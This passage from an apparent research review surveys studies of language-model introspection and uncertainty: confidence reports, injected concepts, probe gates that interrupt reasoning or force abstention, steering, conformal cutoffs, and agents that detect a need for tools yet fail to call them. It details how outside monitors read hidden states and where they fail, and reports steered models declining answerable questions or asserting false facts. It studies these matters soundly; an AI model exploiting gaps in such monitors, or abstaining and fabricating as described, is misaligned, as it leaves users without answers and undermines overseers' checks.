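*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested whether models have privileged access to their own correctness by training two models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to predict both their own and each other's correctness on exam questions. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. This may be because Qwen can answer more of the questions, so the researchers removed the answers from the prompt and repeated the test. They again found little sign that either model had such access.

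*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) compared a model's yes-or-no judgment of whether it would succeed with the average judgment of all the models tested. The average predicted the model's success better than the model's own judgment in all but one case, where the two were nearly identical. On three of six benchmarks, a simple classifier that counted words such as "maybe", "wait" and "stuck" in the model's reasoning about its confidence did at least as well as the model's own confidence score.

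An average of many judgments is less noisy than a single judgment, so a model could have some private information and still be less accurate than the average. A fairer test would measure whether adding the model's own judgment makes the average more accurate.

Models differ in ways that a question's general difficulty doesn't capture. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) measured a question's difficulty by how many of three other models solved it, then compared attempts at questions of equal difficulty. An estimate built from a model's own record of past attempts still ranked its successes above its failures much better than chance. Another model's record didn't provide the same information. This shows that some information about a model's chances of success is specific to that model, but anyone could keep such a record, so it doesn't show that the model can read this information from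 its hidden states.

Some stated confidence looks more like a habit of speech than a reading of an internal signal. Small models' scores often have hardly any useful range, as in the arithmetic experiments where models gave scores at the two ends of the scale. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. It attributes this to models failing to pass on an internal signal, citing Miao and Ungar's finding that the directions for calibration and stated confidence are at right angles. That doesn't rule out a connection between the two, just as it didn't for impossibility and refusal.

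Researchers can also change how uncertain a model sounds. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), they amplified 20 internal features associated with expressions of uncertainty in Qwen3-4B. When asked about starting a fire with kindling, the model then wrote "someone could start a fire" instead of "someone can start a fire". The change presumably didn't make it less able to answer the question. Hedging therefore has its own internal causes, and a model's stated confidence can reflect those rather than the error signal.

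### Asking can change the state

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested whether models' numeric ratings of themselves track their internal states, using eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They studied wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity, not uncertainty. In 100 conversations per model, they asked questions such as how happy the model was from 0 to 9, and compared its ratings with the outputs of linear probes trained for the same states.

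The ratings were only weakly related to the probe's score during the model's previous reply. Where the two were reliably related, the score explained an average of 2.0% of the variation in ratings. The score at the start of the reply to the rating question explained 13.6%. The rating question shifted the score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its value at the start of the reply to an ordinary message. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted it just as much.

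Steering along a probe's direction moved the rating as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state, so the models used this information. But they didn't use it very selectively, since a rating was most strongly associated with its own probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the happiness rating was associated far more with the probe for interest (0.77) than with the one for wellbeing (0.10).

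Confidence ratings may be better, since swapping an internal state from before the rating was requested changed the ratings in Gemma. But researchers validating a confidence rating should measure the error signal both before and after asking for the rating. They should also check that the rating follows this signal more closely than it follows other things, such as the question's topic.

### Injecting a concept

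A confidence report is hard to check because nobody knows exactly what internal state it should describe. Lindsey avoided this problem by putting a known concept into the hidden states of Anthropic's Claude models. For each of 50 randomly chosen words, he recorded the hidden state after the prompt "Tell me about [word]" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts, added the difference to its hidden states, and asked whether it detected anything.

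A trial counted as a success only if the model said it detected an injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Without an injection, the released models made no false reports in 100 trials. The injections didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, which is evidence against the injections simply making it more likely to agree.

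Most trials failed, though in some of them the injection still changed the model's words. With "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting a thought but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". The results also depended on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognized the injected concept.

### Clues in the input and a general alarm

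Singh and colleagues rechecked several positive results by testing what a classifier could predict from the input alone. One result came from Ji-An and colleagues, who had used a direction in Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states to sort sentences about everyday moral conduct into two groups. After seeing labeled examples, the model could predict the group for new sentences. But classifiers that saw only the input's token vectors, before the model's layers had processed them, matched or beat the model. When Singh and colleagues instead used a direction trained on shuffled labels, so that the groups no longer matched the sentences' moral content, the model's accuracy fell to about that of always guessing the larger group.

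They found the same problem in work by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who had asked models to predict how strongly they held a remembered fact, such as Paris being France's capital, when the prompt contradicted it. Llama 3 70B predicted the right one of three levels 46% of the time, and Gemma 3 27B did so 48% of the time. Classifiers that saw only the names of two of the entities involved, and not the contradicting text, scored 50% and 57%.

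Clues in the input can't explain Lindsey's results, because injections leave the text unchanged. Singh and colleagues suspected that the models were instead using a general signal that responds to anything odd. They added trials with no injection, where the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. When the only possible answers were an injection or nothing, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they also reported injections in many of the new trials. When they could also answer "manipulated prompt", Llama did little better than guessing and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened.

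An alarm alone can't explain how Opus 4.1 sometimes named the injected concept. But an alarm combined with a push towards the injected word could make a model report an injection and then name the concept. Lindsey's scoring can't rule this out, and Singh and colleagues' experiments didn't include Claude. Even a general alarm would be useful for seeking help if it also went off before ordinary mistakes.

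### Inside models that report correctly

Two mechanistic studies from autumn 2026 traced how internal information reaches a model's reports about itself. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten labeled tokens, or nowhere, and asked the model for the token's label or "none". They scored only the first token of the reply, so the model couldn't use its own text as a clue. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

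| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

With random directions of the same size, accuracy fell below chance, so the models weren't just locating the largest disturbance. However, the results overstate how well the models locate concepts in general, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best. Llama's accuracy also depended on the labels. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, it gave the correct answer, "none", in only 13% of the trials without an injection.

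The researchers traced the reports to attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. In the middle layers, 32 "gate heads" affected whether the model reported a position, and one or two later "router heads" helped select the position. Resetting the gate heads to their values from a run without an injection suppressed reports, even when the router heads still supplied the position. A model can have the information needed for a correct report and still answer "none".

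In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) studied whether a model's choices and its description of those choices have a common cause. They trained Qwen3 32B to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, each with hidden preferences. For example, Gregor Samsa might care more about a washing machine's noise than its price. They never trained the model to describe these preferences, but asked it to do so in separate conversations.

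The model learned to act on the hidden preferences before it could describe them well. Early in training, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden preferences, but its descriptions had a correlation of only 0.25 with the preferences its choices revealed. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

The researchers then made 32 matched pairs of models, one accurate at describing its choices and one not, and measured how much each trained component contributed to choices and to descriptions. The overlap between these two patterns of contribution averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern. Descriptions depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choices also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

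These preferences aren't uncertainty. Also, of the Qwen3 models trained in the usual way, only the largest showed the late improvement. Still, the experiment offers a way to check a trained confidence report by more than its accuracy. If the report and the decision to abstain read the same signal, they should depend on many of the same components.

### The number changed when the answer did not

Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) comes closest to connecting these experiments with stated confidence. He altered hidden states at layer 16 of eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, then asked the models whether their computation had changed and how confident they were in their answer. In sham trials, he left the hidden states unchanged.

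None of the models could tell the two apart. In the two models with the most data, the AUROC of the yes-or-no reports was 0.5007 across 11,216 pairs of trials. The other six had far fewer usable trials, so the evidence about them is weaker. Linear probes on the first two models detected the alterations with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, so the models' internal states contained the information. After Ferrara trained one of these two, Qwen2.5 7B, to report such alterations, it answered all 200 test trials correctly.

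Before that training, Qwen reported no change in every usable trial. Yet its average confidence in that answer was 0.86 in sham trials and 0.62 after an alteration, and confidence distinguished the two kinds of trial with an AUROC of 0.647. For a second model, GLM-4 9B, confidence predicted whether its reports were correct with an AUROC of 0.587. These were the two highest of eight results, and Ferrara treats the second as only suggestive because he didn't correct for selecting them.

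Qwen's confidence score carried information that its answer didn't, but this isn't necessarily introspection. Altering the hidden states could have changed the score directly, without the model representing the alteration.

The results also depend on what researchers alter. Llama 3.1 8B located many of the injections made by Zou and colleagues, but performed at about chance in Ferrara's test. Zou and colleagues chose the concepts, layer and strength that worked best, while Ferrara's alterations did not correspond to any concept.

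### Testing a trained "I am unsure"

Ferrara's training result suggests that developers can teach a model to report an internal state that it didn't report before. But if the examples that teach it to say "I am unsure" are mostly long questions about obscure people, it can succeed in training by recognizing that style of question instead of reading its internal signal. It might then fail to ask for help with a short coding task that it is about to get wrong, even if its error signal is clear.

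A model that judges questions from an outsider's perspective would do better, since it could still ask for help with tasks that most models fail. But it would miss failures peculiar to itself, such as not knowing a common fact it never learned.

An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by using questions on which they disagree. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) describes such mismatches, where a model is confident on a problem that is hard for others or unsure on one that is easy for them. Researchers would first ask several similar models each question many times. They would then test the trained model on new questions of three kinds:

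| Test question | If it reads its error signal | If it judges as an outsider | If it follows style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary style; only this model fails | Unsure | Confident | Confident |
| Ordinary style; only this model succeeds | Confident | Unsure | Confident |
| Style of the "unsure" training examples; all models succeed | Confident | Confident | Unsure |

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) offers a template for the controls. It had models choose whether to answer a question or delegate it, then tested whether a model's earlier performance predicted its choice after controlling for the question's topic, length, human-rated difficulty and, for some models, the model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

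Before testing the trained model, researchers should confirm that a probe can still separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones on the new questions. Otherwise, if the model fails to output "I am unsure", the reason might only be that the internal signal is missing.

The last step would be to change the signal while keeping each question's text fixed, using the swap that worked in Gemma. The swapped-in states should come from questions in the same style, so that the swap doesn't also change the style. If the model starts saying "I am unsure" when a state from a question it gets right is replaced with one from a question it fails, the phrase depends on the internal signal. If the swap has no effect but rewording the question does, the model has learned to tie the phrase to the question's wording.

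## Making the decision from outside: probe gates and steering

A developer with a working probe doesn't need the model to report its uncertainty or act on it. A *probe gate* is an outside rule that overrides the model's decision, without changing the model, and makes it abstain or ask a question when the probe's score passes a set value. Steering changes the hidden states so that the model itself abstains, but it can also change other behavior.

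### How a probe gate works

To build a gate for unanswerable questions, a developer would:

1. Collect questions with known labels and split them into three parts, keeping matched pairs together.
2. Train a probe on the hidden states from the first part.
3. Score the second part, the calibration data, and choose a cutoff. This could be the lowest cutoff that stops no more than 10% of the answerable questions.
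4. Count how many questions of each kind the gate stops in the third part, without adjusting the cutoff afterwards.
5. In use, score each new question before the model replies. If the score is above the cutoff, print a fixed abstention or have the model ask a clarifying question. Otherwise, let the model answer.

A gate for likely errors works the same way, using error labels.

Developers can choose the cutoff in other ways. Kamiński and colleagues used the calibration data to turn scores into probabilities and stopped questions with a probability above 0.5. Wagner tried 200 cutoffs and aimed for an error rate of at most 10% among the questions the model answered.

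### When fewer questions are unanswerable

Often half the questions in a test set are unanswerable, but the share may be different among the questions users ask. The table shows how a gate that stops 80% of unanswerable questions and 10% of answerable ones would perform as unanswerable questions become rarer.

| Unanswerable share of all questions | Coverage | Unanswerable share of stopped questions | Unanswerable share of answered questions |
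| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 55% | 89% | 18% |
| 10% | 83% | 47% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 89% | 7% | 0.2% |

The probe's AUROC is the same in every row, but in the last row more than nine in ten of the questions the gate stops have answers.

Turning scores into probabilities doesn't solve this. If half of the calibration questions were unanswerable but only 10% of users' questions are, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a real probability of 10%. The developer would have to raise the cutoff to 0.9 to stop only the questions that are more likely than not to be unanswerable. Stopping a fixed share of questions can be worse. If only 10% of questions were unanswerable, a gate that always stops half of all questions would stop at least 44% of the answerable ones.

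*VERS* (2026) describes a probe that predicts, at each paragraph break in a model's reasoning, whether a useful episode of doubt is about to begin. Its AUROC was 0.84, but such episodes follow only about 0.5% of breaks. A gate that fired at the highest-scoring 10% of breaks caught 37% of the episodes, so only about 2% of its alarms were correct.

### Interrupting a model's reasoning

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the fullest test of a gate on unanswerable questions in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. They studied five models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, that write out long reasoning before they answer. Their main dataset, SUM, contains competition math problems made unanswerable by changes such as deleting a key fact. One problem asks for [(1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3] − [1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3)] without defining ⊗. In one reply, a model treated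 ⊗ as addition and answered 0.

The models had instructions to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. They did so on 18% to 52% of 1,000 unanswerable problems and made up an answer on 17% to 29%. On the remaining 31% to 54%, they were still reasoning when they reached the 10,000-token limit, often after remarking that something was missing.

Liu and colleagues then interrupted the reasoning at various points and asked for an immediate answer. The models abstained at least once on 53% to 85% of the problems where they had run out of tokens, but at only 10% to 28% of the interruptions. When asked to explain why a problem was unanswerable, they did so correctly for 81% to 99% of the problems they had failed to decline. That figure is weaker evidence of recognition than it seems, because the request reveals that the problem has a flaw.

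Liu and colleagues built the gate around a linear probe trained on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. The probe reads the output of one layer's attention step at each token of the reasoning, and the gate averages the probe's predictions so far. If the average passes the cutoff at the end of a segment, the gate adds an instruction to the reasoning and cuts the reasoning short. The instruction warns that information may be missing, forbids assumptions and tells the model to stop and reply "I don't know" if its reasoning depends on anything undefined. The model can still answer, but it has to decide again under pressure to abstain.

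They compared the probe with three monitors that use only the model's interim answers. One triggers the instruction at any interim "I don't know", another after three in a row, and a third when the model's confidence in an "I don't know" exceeds 0.95. Each cell gives the percentage of unanswerable problems that the model correctly declined, then its accuracy on answerable ones. UMWP is a set of easier word problems.

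| Trigger | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, SUM | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, SUM | Qwen3-8B, SUM | Qwen3-8B, UMWP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 16.9 / 61.9 | 21.1 / 69.7 | 47.2 / 60.9 | 80.0 / 94.3 |
| Probe | 60.9 / 60.9 | 73.9 / 67.3 | 75.3 / 61.6 | 87.3 / 93.7 |
| Any "I don't know" | 53.1 / 58.1 | 41.6 / 66.8 | 67.3 / 60.2 | 91.3 / 90.0 |
| Three in a row | 47.9 / 59.8 | 35.7 / 69.3 | 61.6 / 61.3 | 87.3 / 92.7 |
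| Confident "I don't know" | 37.0 / 61.3 | 31.2 / 69.4 | 64.3 / 61.3 | 90.3 / 91.3 |

On SUM, the probe led to the most correct abstentions in all five models, and accuracy on answerable problems never fell by more than 2.5 points, or about seven of the 284 problems. The probe's lead is smaller where models already abstain often. For Qwen3-8B on UMWP, reacting to any interim "I don't know" caught 4 points more of the unanswerable problems than the probe did, but accuracy on answerable ones was 3.7 points lower.

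The models were allowed to say "I don't know" and the probe used only what they had computed, so the gate's success is good evidence that the models had the information and left much of it unused. It doesn't show why they left it unused, but a badly placed threshold for abstaining is plausible, since changing the instructions was enough to produce many more abstentions. At the points where the gate fired on SUM, R1-Distill-Llama-8B answered "I don't know" in 30% of cases before the change and 78% after it.

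The instruction also makes the result harder to interpret. Early stopping without it raised that model's correct abstentions only to 26.1%. The study has no condition that adds the instruction to every problem, so it's unclear how much the probe's choice of problems preserved accuracy on the answerable ones. The probe transferred from SUM to UMWP without retraining, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.97, but the cutoff changed from 0.6 to 0.5.

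### Quitting when success becomes unlikely

A gate can also watch for an error signal and stop an attempt partway through. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, give this a simple rule. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and abstaining earns a fixed reward *r*. At each token *t*, the system estimates

*V*ₜ = P(final answer is right | question and text so far)

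and stops if *V*ₜ < *r*. If *V*ₜ is accurate, this can't lower the average reward compared with never abstaining, because it only replaces continuations worth less than *r*.

The rule can still stop too early. Suppose *r* is 0.3, *V*ₜ is 0.25, and the next line will reveal whether the attempt will succeed. Stopping now earns 0.3. Reading one more line and then stopping only if the attempt will fail earns 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.475 on average. The paper proves that the rule beats checking once at a fixed point if attempts whose *V*ₜ falls below *r* don't recover by that point.

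Davidov and colleagues estimated *V*ₜ by training a small neural network on the last layer's hidden states, with each attempt's final result as the label for all its tokens. They set the cutoff on held-out data to produce a target abstention rate, and the actual rate was within 1.2 points of that target on average.

The gain was largest on hard problems. Phi-3-mini answered 16% of the OlympiadBench competition problems correctly. When the system stopped 90% of attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the best method that checked only once. With the same share stopped, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best one-time check. Stopping 90% of attempts also discards many that would have succeeded, at least for Qwen.

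The probes transferred between OlympiadBench and GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. A probe trained on GSM8K did nearly as well on OlympiadBench as one trained on OlympiadBench itself. Transfer in the other direction was slightly worse, but the transferred probes beat every baseline in both directions. A cutoff set on easy problems should stop a larger share of attempts on hard ones, so developers would need to reset it to get a particular abstention rate. Both datasets are math problems with checkable answers, so the result is only weak evidence about other kinds of task.

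In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to agents, which work through a task over many rounds of acting and reading the results. They tested three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters in two simulated environments, the crafting game TextCraft and the online shop WebShop. After each of the first six rounds, a linear probe scored the run's risk of failure, and a gate ended the run if the score was too high.

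Checking repeatedly makes calibration harder. If two gates each let through 98% of the runs that would succeed, together they let through 98% if they stop the same runs, but only 96% if they stop different ones. The researchers therefore searched 46,656 combinations of settings for the one that saved the most tokens while keeping the share of successful runs two percentage points above their target. They then tested that combination on other tasks.

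With a target of keeping 90% of successful runs, the gates together saved 25% to 60% of generated tokens, depending on the model and environment. The best single gate saved 3% to 40%. At a stricter target of 95%, monitoring only simple features of behavior, such as token probabilities and error messages, saved less than using the probe. For Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, for example, it saved 10%, compared with 42% for the probe. A language model reading the whole transcript might be a stronger competitor to the probe, but the experiments didn't include one.

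A developer who wants a guarantee that the gates will keep a share ρ of successful runs needs fresh runs to check them. Even if every successful run in the check survives, 95% confidence requires

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(ρ)

successful runs. For ρ = 0.99 that is 299, however good the probe is. The gates also need new labeled runs whenever the tasks change.

### Asking a teacher or a user

Stopping a bad attempt only requires detecting it. If the gate makes the model ask for help instead, the help also has to work.

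Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, tested a probe gate on a student model that could question a teacher while solving math problems. At a possible stopping point, the student drafts several questions. A probe reads the student's hidden states before and after each draft and predicts how often the student would reach the right answer. If the lowest prediction is 0.6 or less, the gate sends the draft with the highest prediction to the teacher, and the student uses the reply to rewrite its last step. In most experiments, the teacher was another copy of the student. The more selective version of the gate also required a separate scoring model to rate the step as weak.

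This version fired on 539 attempts, 51% of which were on problems the student had originally got wrong, compared with 21% when intervening on nearly every attempt. The gate was therefore fairly good at identifying these problems. But accuracy on the attempts where it fired rose by only 0.2 percentage points, because a gain of about 7 points on the problems the student had got wrong was offset by a loss of about 7 points on those it had got right.

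Some of this movement would have happened without any questions, since a model that solves a problem in five tries out of five may still fail on a sixth. But that doesn't explain the lack of a net gain. An obvious explanation is that the teacher was a copy of the student, which will often have the same gaps, and the gate estimated only whether the student was on course to succeed, not how much asking would help. When the 1.7-billion-parameter student had a 14-billion-parameter teacher instead, the selective gate helped slightly, but asking on a fixed schedule gave worse results than it had with the copy as teacher.

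Kamiński and colleagues found a similar gap with a simulated user who did have the missing information. They built 423 conversations in which a user reveals the requirements of a task one message at a time, and used four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. When the gate classified the information so far as insufficient, it made the model ask a clarifying question, which the simulated user answered.

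Between 74% and 88% of the gate's interruptions came when information was missing, compared with 54% to 58% for a gate that fired at random. Its success rate on the tasks was within 8 points of a gate that was always right about whether information was missing. Yet it didn't reliably beat letting the model answer normally, or having the model restate the user's messages before its final answer. The researchers conclude that most of the remaining gap comes from how the models use the clarifications, so a better probe would help little.

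These gates needed probes trained on conversations. Probes trained on single questions classified the information as sufficient one or two messages too early in 74% to 98% of conversations. Even the probes trained on conversations were no better than a classifier that used only the words in the user's messages, so in this case the gate didn't need the hidden states.

### What conformal abstention guarantees

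*Conformal* methods set a cutoff that comes with a mathematical guarantee, whatever the quality of the score. In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) first give each of *n* calibration questions an uncertainty score. To answer a share 1 − α of questions, they sort the scores and use the one at position (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up, as the cutoff. The model answers a new question only if the question's score is at or below the cutoff.

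With 99 calibration questions and a target of 60%, the cutoff is the 60th lowest score. The guarantee assumes that the new question is *exchangeable* with the calibration questions, meaning that every order of the 100 questions was equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th (ignoring ties), so the model has exactly a 60% chance of answering, even if the scores are random numbers.

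A guarantee about correctness needs one more step. Let *c* be the number of calibration questions that the model gets right, and let 1 − β be a lower bound on the chance that the gate lets a right answer through. Bayes' rule then gives

P(right | answered) ≥ (1 − β) / (1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1)) × *c*/*n*

Suppose the model gets 50 of the 99 questions right, and 45 of those are below the cutoff. Then 1 − β is 45/51, and the bound is about 73%. In the calibration data, the model gets 45 of the 60 answered questions right, or 75%.

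This second guarantee is less secure than the first. It uses *c*/*n*, the accuracy measured on the calibration questions, in place of the model's true accuracy, and with 99 questions the two could easily differ by 5 points. It also doesn't ensure any particular accuracy, and if the score is no better than guessing, the bound is roughly the model's ordinary accuracy.

So most of the benefit depends on the score. Xu and colleagues adjusted each token's probability using measurements of how the model's layers change its internal representation. On six datasets with Gemma 3 4B, the adjusted score had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.86, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for the unadjusted probabilities. Answers that passed the gate were right 75% of the time on average. The adjustment required graded answers beyond those used for calibration.

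Exchangeability fails if users start asking about new subjects, or if unanswerable questions become more or less common. It can also fail when the questions stay the same but the model is run differently. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models on four datasets, changing the sampling temperature or lowering the precision of the weights after calibration. These changes alter the scores, and evaluations that left them out substantially overstated how reliable the models would be in use.

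### Steering the model to abstain

Adding a one-line instruction to the prompt is simpler than building a gate. Kamiński and colleagues found that, on single questions, their gate abstained better than an unassisted model but worse than a model given such an instruction. Instructions can make a model too cautious, though. *Dr. No* (2026) reports that telling models to reply "unanswerable" to flawed questions about images improved results on those questions, but accuracy on answerable ones collapsed. It proposes steering internal features related to abstention as a more precise alternative.

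Steering can also make models decline answerable questions, and Lavi and colleagues made models decline nearly all of them this way. Strong steering can also produce degenerate text. A steered model may make false statements instead of abstaining. When Lim and colleagues steered Gemma 3 with an abstention direction, it generated text calling their question about Cleopatra a trick and claiming that neither Julius Caesar nor Mark Antony had children.

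To limit such damage, Sadeghi and Becker capped steering at the strength that changed a model's predictions on unrelated Wikipedia sentences by a small, fixed amount. They had three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters answer 4,000 factual questions six times each. When all six answers to a question were wrong, they classed the error as "confident" if the first answer recurred in at least four of the other five, and "uncertain" if it seldom recurred.

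Steering towards "unknown" raised abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points on uncertain errors but by only 2 to 5 points on confident ones, which are the hardest to catch by asking a model the same question several times. When the model had given the right answer in another attempt, steering rarely recovered it.

Sadeghi and Becker also used a probe gate to decide which questions to steer. They wanted to keep at least 80% of the added abstention on uncertain errors while cutting the added abstention on correctly answered questions by at least half. The gate protected correct answers, but only Qwen3.5 9B met both conditions.

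## Agents that detect a need for help and do not ask

A probe gate can force an agent to ask for help, but most agents decide for themselves when to call a tool, ask a person or hand over a task. To find out why they decide badly, researchers have to measure, on the same tasks, whether agents recognize that they need help and whether they act on it.

### Needing a tool depends on the model

Many benchmarks label each question in advance as needing a tool or not. That works for today's weather, which no model can know without a tool, but not for 867 × 671, which one model can multiply reliably and another can't. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) therefore had each model attempt every question ten times without tools. They counted a model as needing the tool for a question if it failed at least once.

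They then gave four small models a calculator and 4,000 arithmetic problems, and recorded when each model used it.

| Model | Problems where it needed the calculator | Used it when needed | Used it when not needed | Wrong choices overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B | 14% | 76% | 45% | 42% |
| Qwen3 4B | 21% | 30% | 15% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 26% | 14% | 39% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52% | 25% | 31% | 54% |

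Llama 3.2 3B used the calculator less often when it needed to than when it didn't. On 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions, the four models made the wrong choice about whether to use a search engine 31% to 42% of the time.

Some of these "wrong" choices were reasonable. Under the definition, a model that gets a sum right nine times out of ten counts as needing the calculator, but it loses little by skipping it. The definition also doesn't account for whether the tool would help. For example, a search about a common misconception might return the misconception.

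### Splitting errors between recognition and action

To trace the wrong choices, Cheng and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict whether the model needed the tool, and treated the probe's output as the model's recognition. They read the last layer at the last token of the question, just before the model starts its reply. If the probe was wrong and the model acted in line with it, they counted a recognition error. If the probe was right and the model did the opposite, they counted an action error.

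Action errors were by far the larger group for both models traced, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Many occurred where the probe's score was close to 0 or 1, not only in borderline cases.

This method probably attributes too many of the model's errors to a failure to act on its own judgment. The researchers trained the probe to match the correct choice, so its output isn't necessarily a judgment that the model made. Long sums are harder than short ones, so a program that only counted digits might also predict fairly well when the model needs help. Comparing that program's output with the model's calls would also produce many "action errors".

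The researchers also forced the models to follow the probe, which means that any remaining wrong choices are the probe's own errors. The table compares this with a much simpler rule, never using the tool. (Those figures come from all the questions and the others from a held-out part.)

| Model and questions | Wrong choices, model decides | Wrong choices, never use the tool | Wrong choices, follow the probe |
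| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B, arithmetic | 42% | 14% | 9% |
| Qwen3 8B, TruthfulQA | 30% | 26% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 38% | 41% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 29% | 28% | 16% |

For Qwen3 8B on arithmetic, most of the improvement could come from using the calculator less. Llama's arithmetic result is better evidence of an unused signal, because no fixed rule performs nearly as well as the probe.

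Cheng and colleagues attribute the gap between recognizing the need for a tool and calling one to the geometry of the models' internal representations. In the late layers at the last token, the direction for needing a tool was nearly perpendicular to the direction for calling one, with cosines of −0.02 and 0.03 in the final layer of the larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. As with impossible questions and refusal, near-perpendicular directions don't rule out a connection between the two.

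Asking the models directly didn't solve the problem. When they were asked before starting whether they needed a tool, their answers were a poor guide to actual need, and Llama 3.1 8B said it didn't need one for any TruthfulQA question. But on arithmetic, the models then did what they had said they would in 80% to 98% of cases. Being asked also changed their tool use on 18% to 49% of the arithmetic problems.

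### A sentence that turns the signal into calls

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in 18 simulated environments with tasks of graded difficulty. Easy tasks included computing 20 + 20 and naming the capital of France. Hard ones included trillion-scale arithmetic and questions about fictional places, whose answers no model could have learned. A task counted as needing a tool if the model got it wrong without one.

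Linear probes predicted this from the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96. Some of this accuracy comes from visible difficulty, such as the size of a trillion-scale product, but the AUROC was still 0.83 to 0.96 within each level of difficulty. The researchers don't claim to have ruled out other surface cues.

They used the probe's output to choose the first sentence of the model's reply, either "I need to use a tool for this question" or "I can solve this directly without using a tool". The model then continued the reply and could still do the opposite of what that sentence said. The table shows the results on 2,250 tasks that needed at most one step of tool use.

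| Model | Probe AUROC | Accuracy, default | Accuracy, with sentence | Tool calls, default | Tool calls, with sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.89 | 88.2% | 88.3% | 2,709 | 2,128 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.95 | 89.2% | 88.5% | 2,118 | 1,309 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.96 | 93.7% | 92.4% | 2,211 | 1,227 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.95 | 94.1% | 90.1% | 2,404 | 1,155 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 79.5% | 69.7% | 3,708 | 2,381 |
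| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.94 | 83.1% | 88.3% | 4,377 | 2,871 |

Averaged over the models, tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points, but accuracy fell by almost 10 points for one Llama model and rose by 5 for the other. For Qwen3 4B, the researchers also tried choosing the sentence by asking the model whether it could manage without tools. At about the same number of calls, accuracy was 87.1% with the model's own answer and 90.4% with the probe.

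Most of the benefit here comes from preventing unnecessary calls, which are the opposite of failing to ask. Without intervention, Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. But the same model made too few calls on tasks that chained three dependent steps. On those tasks, the sentence raised its calls from 985 to 1,789 and its accuracy from 62% to 80%. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 40% to 60%. These figures use the best of five probe cutoffs, though both models improved at all five.

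The Llama models did much worse when they had to reason, before acting, about whether they needed a tool. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the single-step tasks fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, because it recognized that it needed a tool and wrote that it would call one, but then failed to write the call in the required format.

### A verb can decide whether a model calls a tool

If a model has an internal signal that it needs help, something else must often determine whether it calls a tool. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied coding requests where changing one verb changes whether the model calls a tool. For example, the model calls a tool when asked to "write" a function but replies in text when asked to "discuss" it. They kept only pairs of requests where this happened, and computed a difference-in-means direction from 300 of those pairs.

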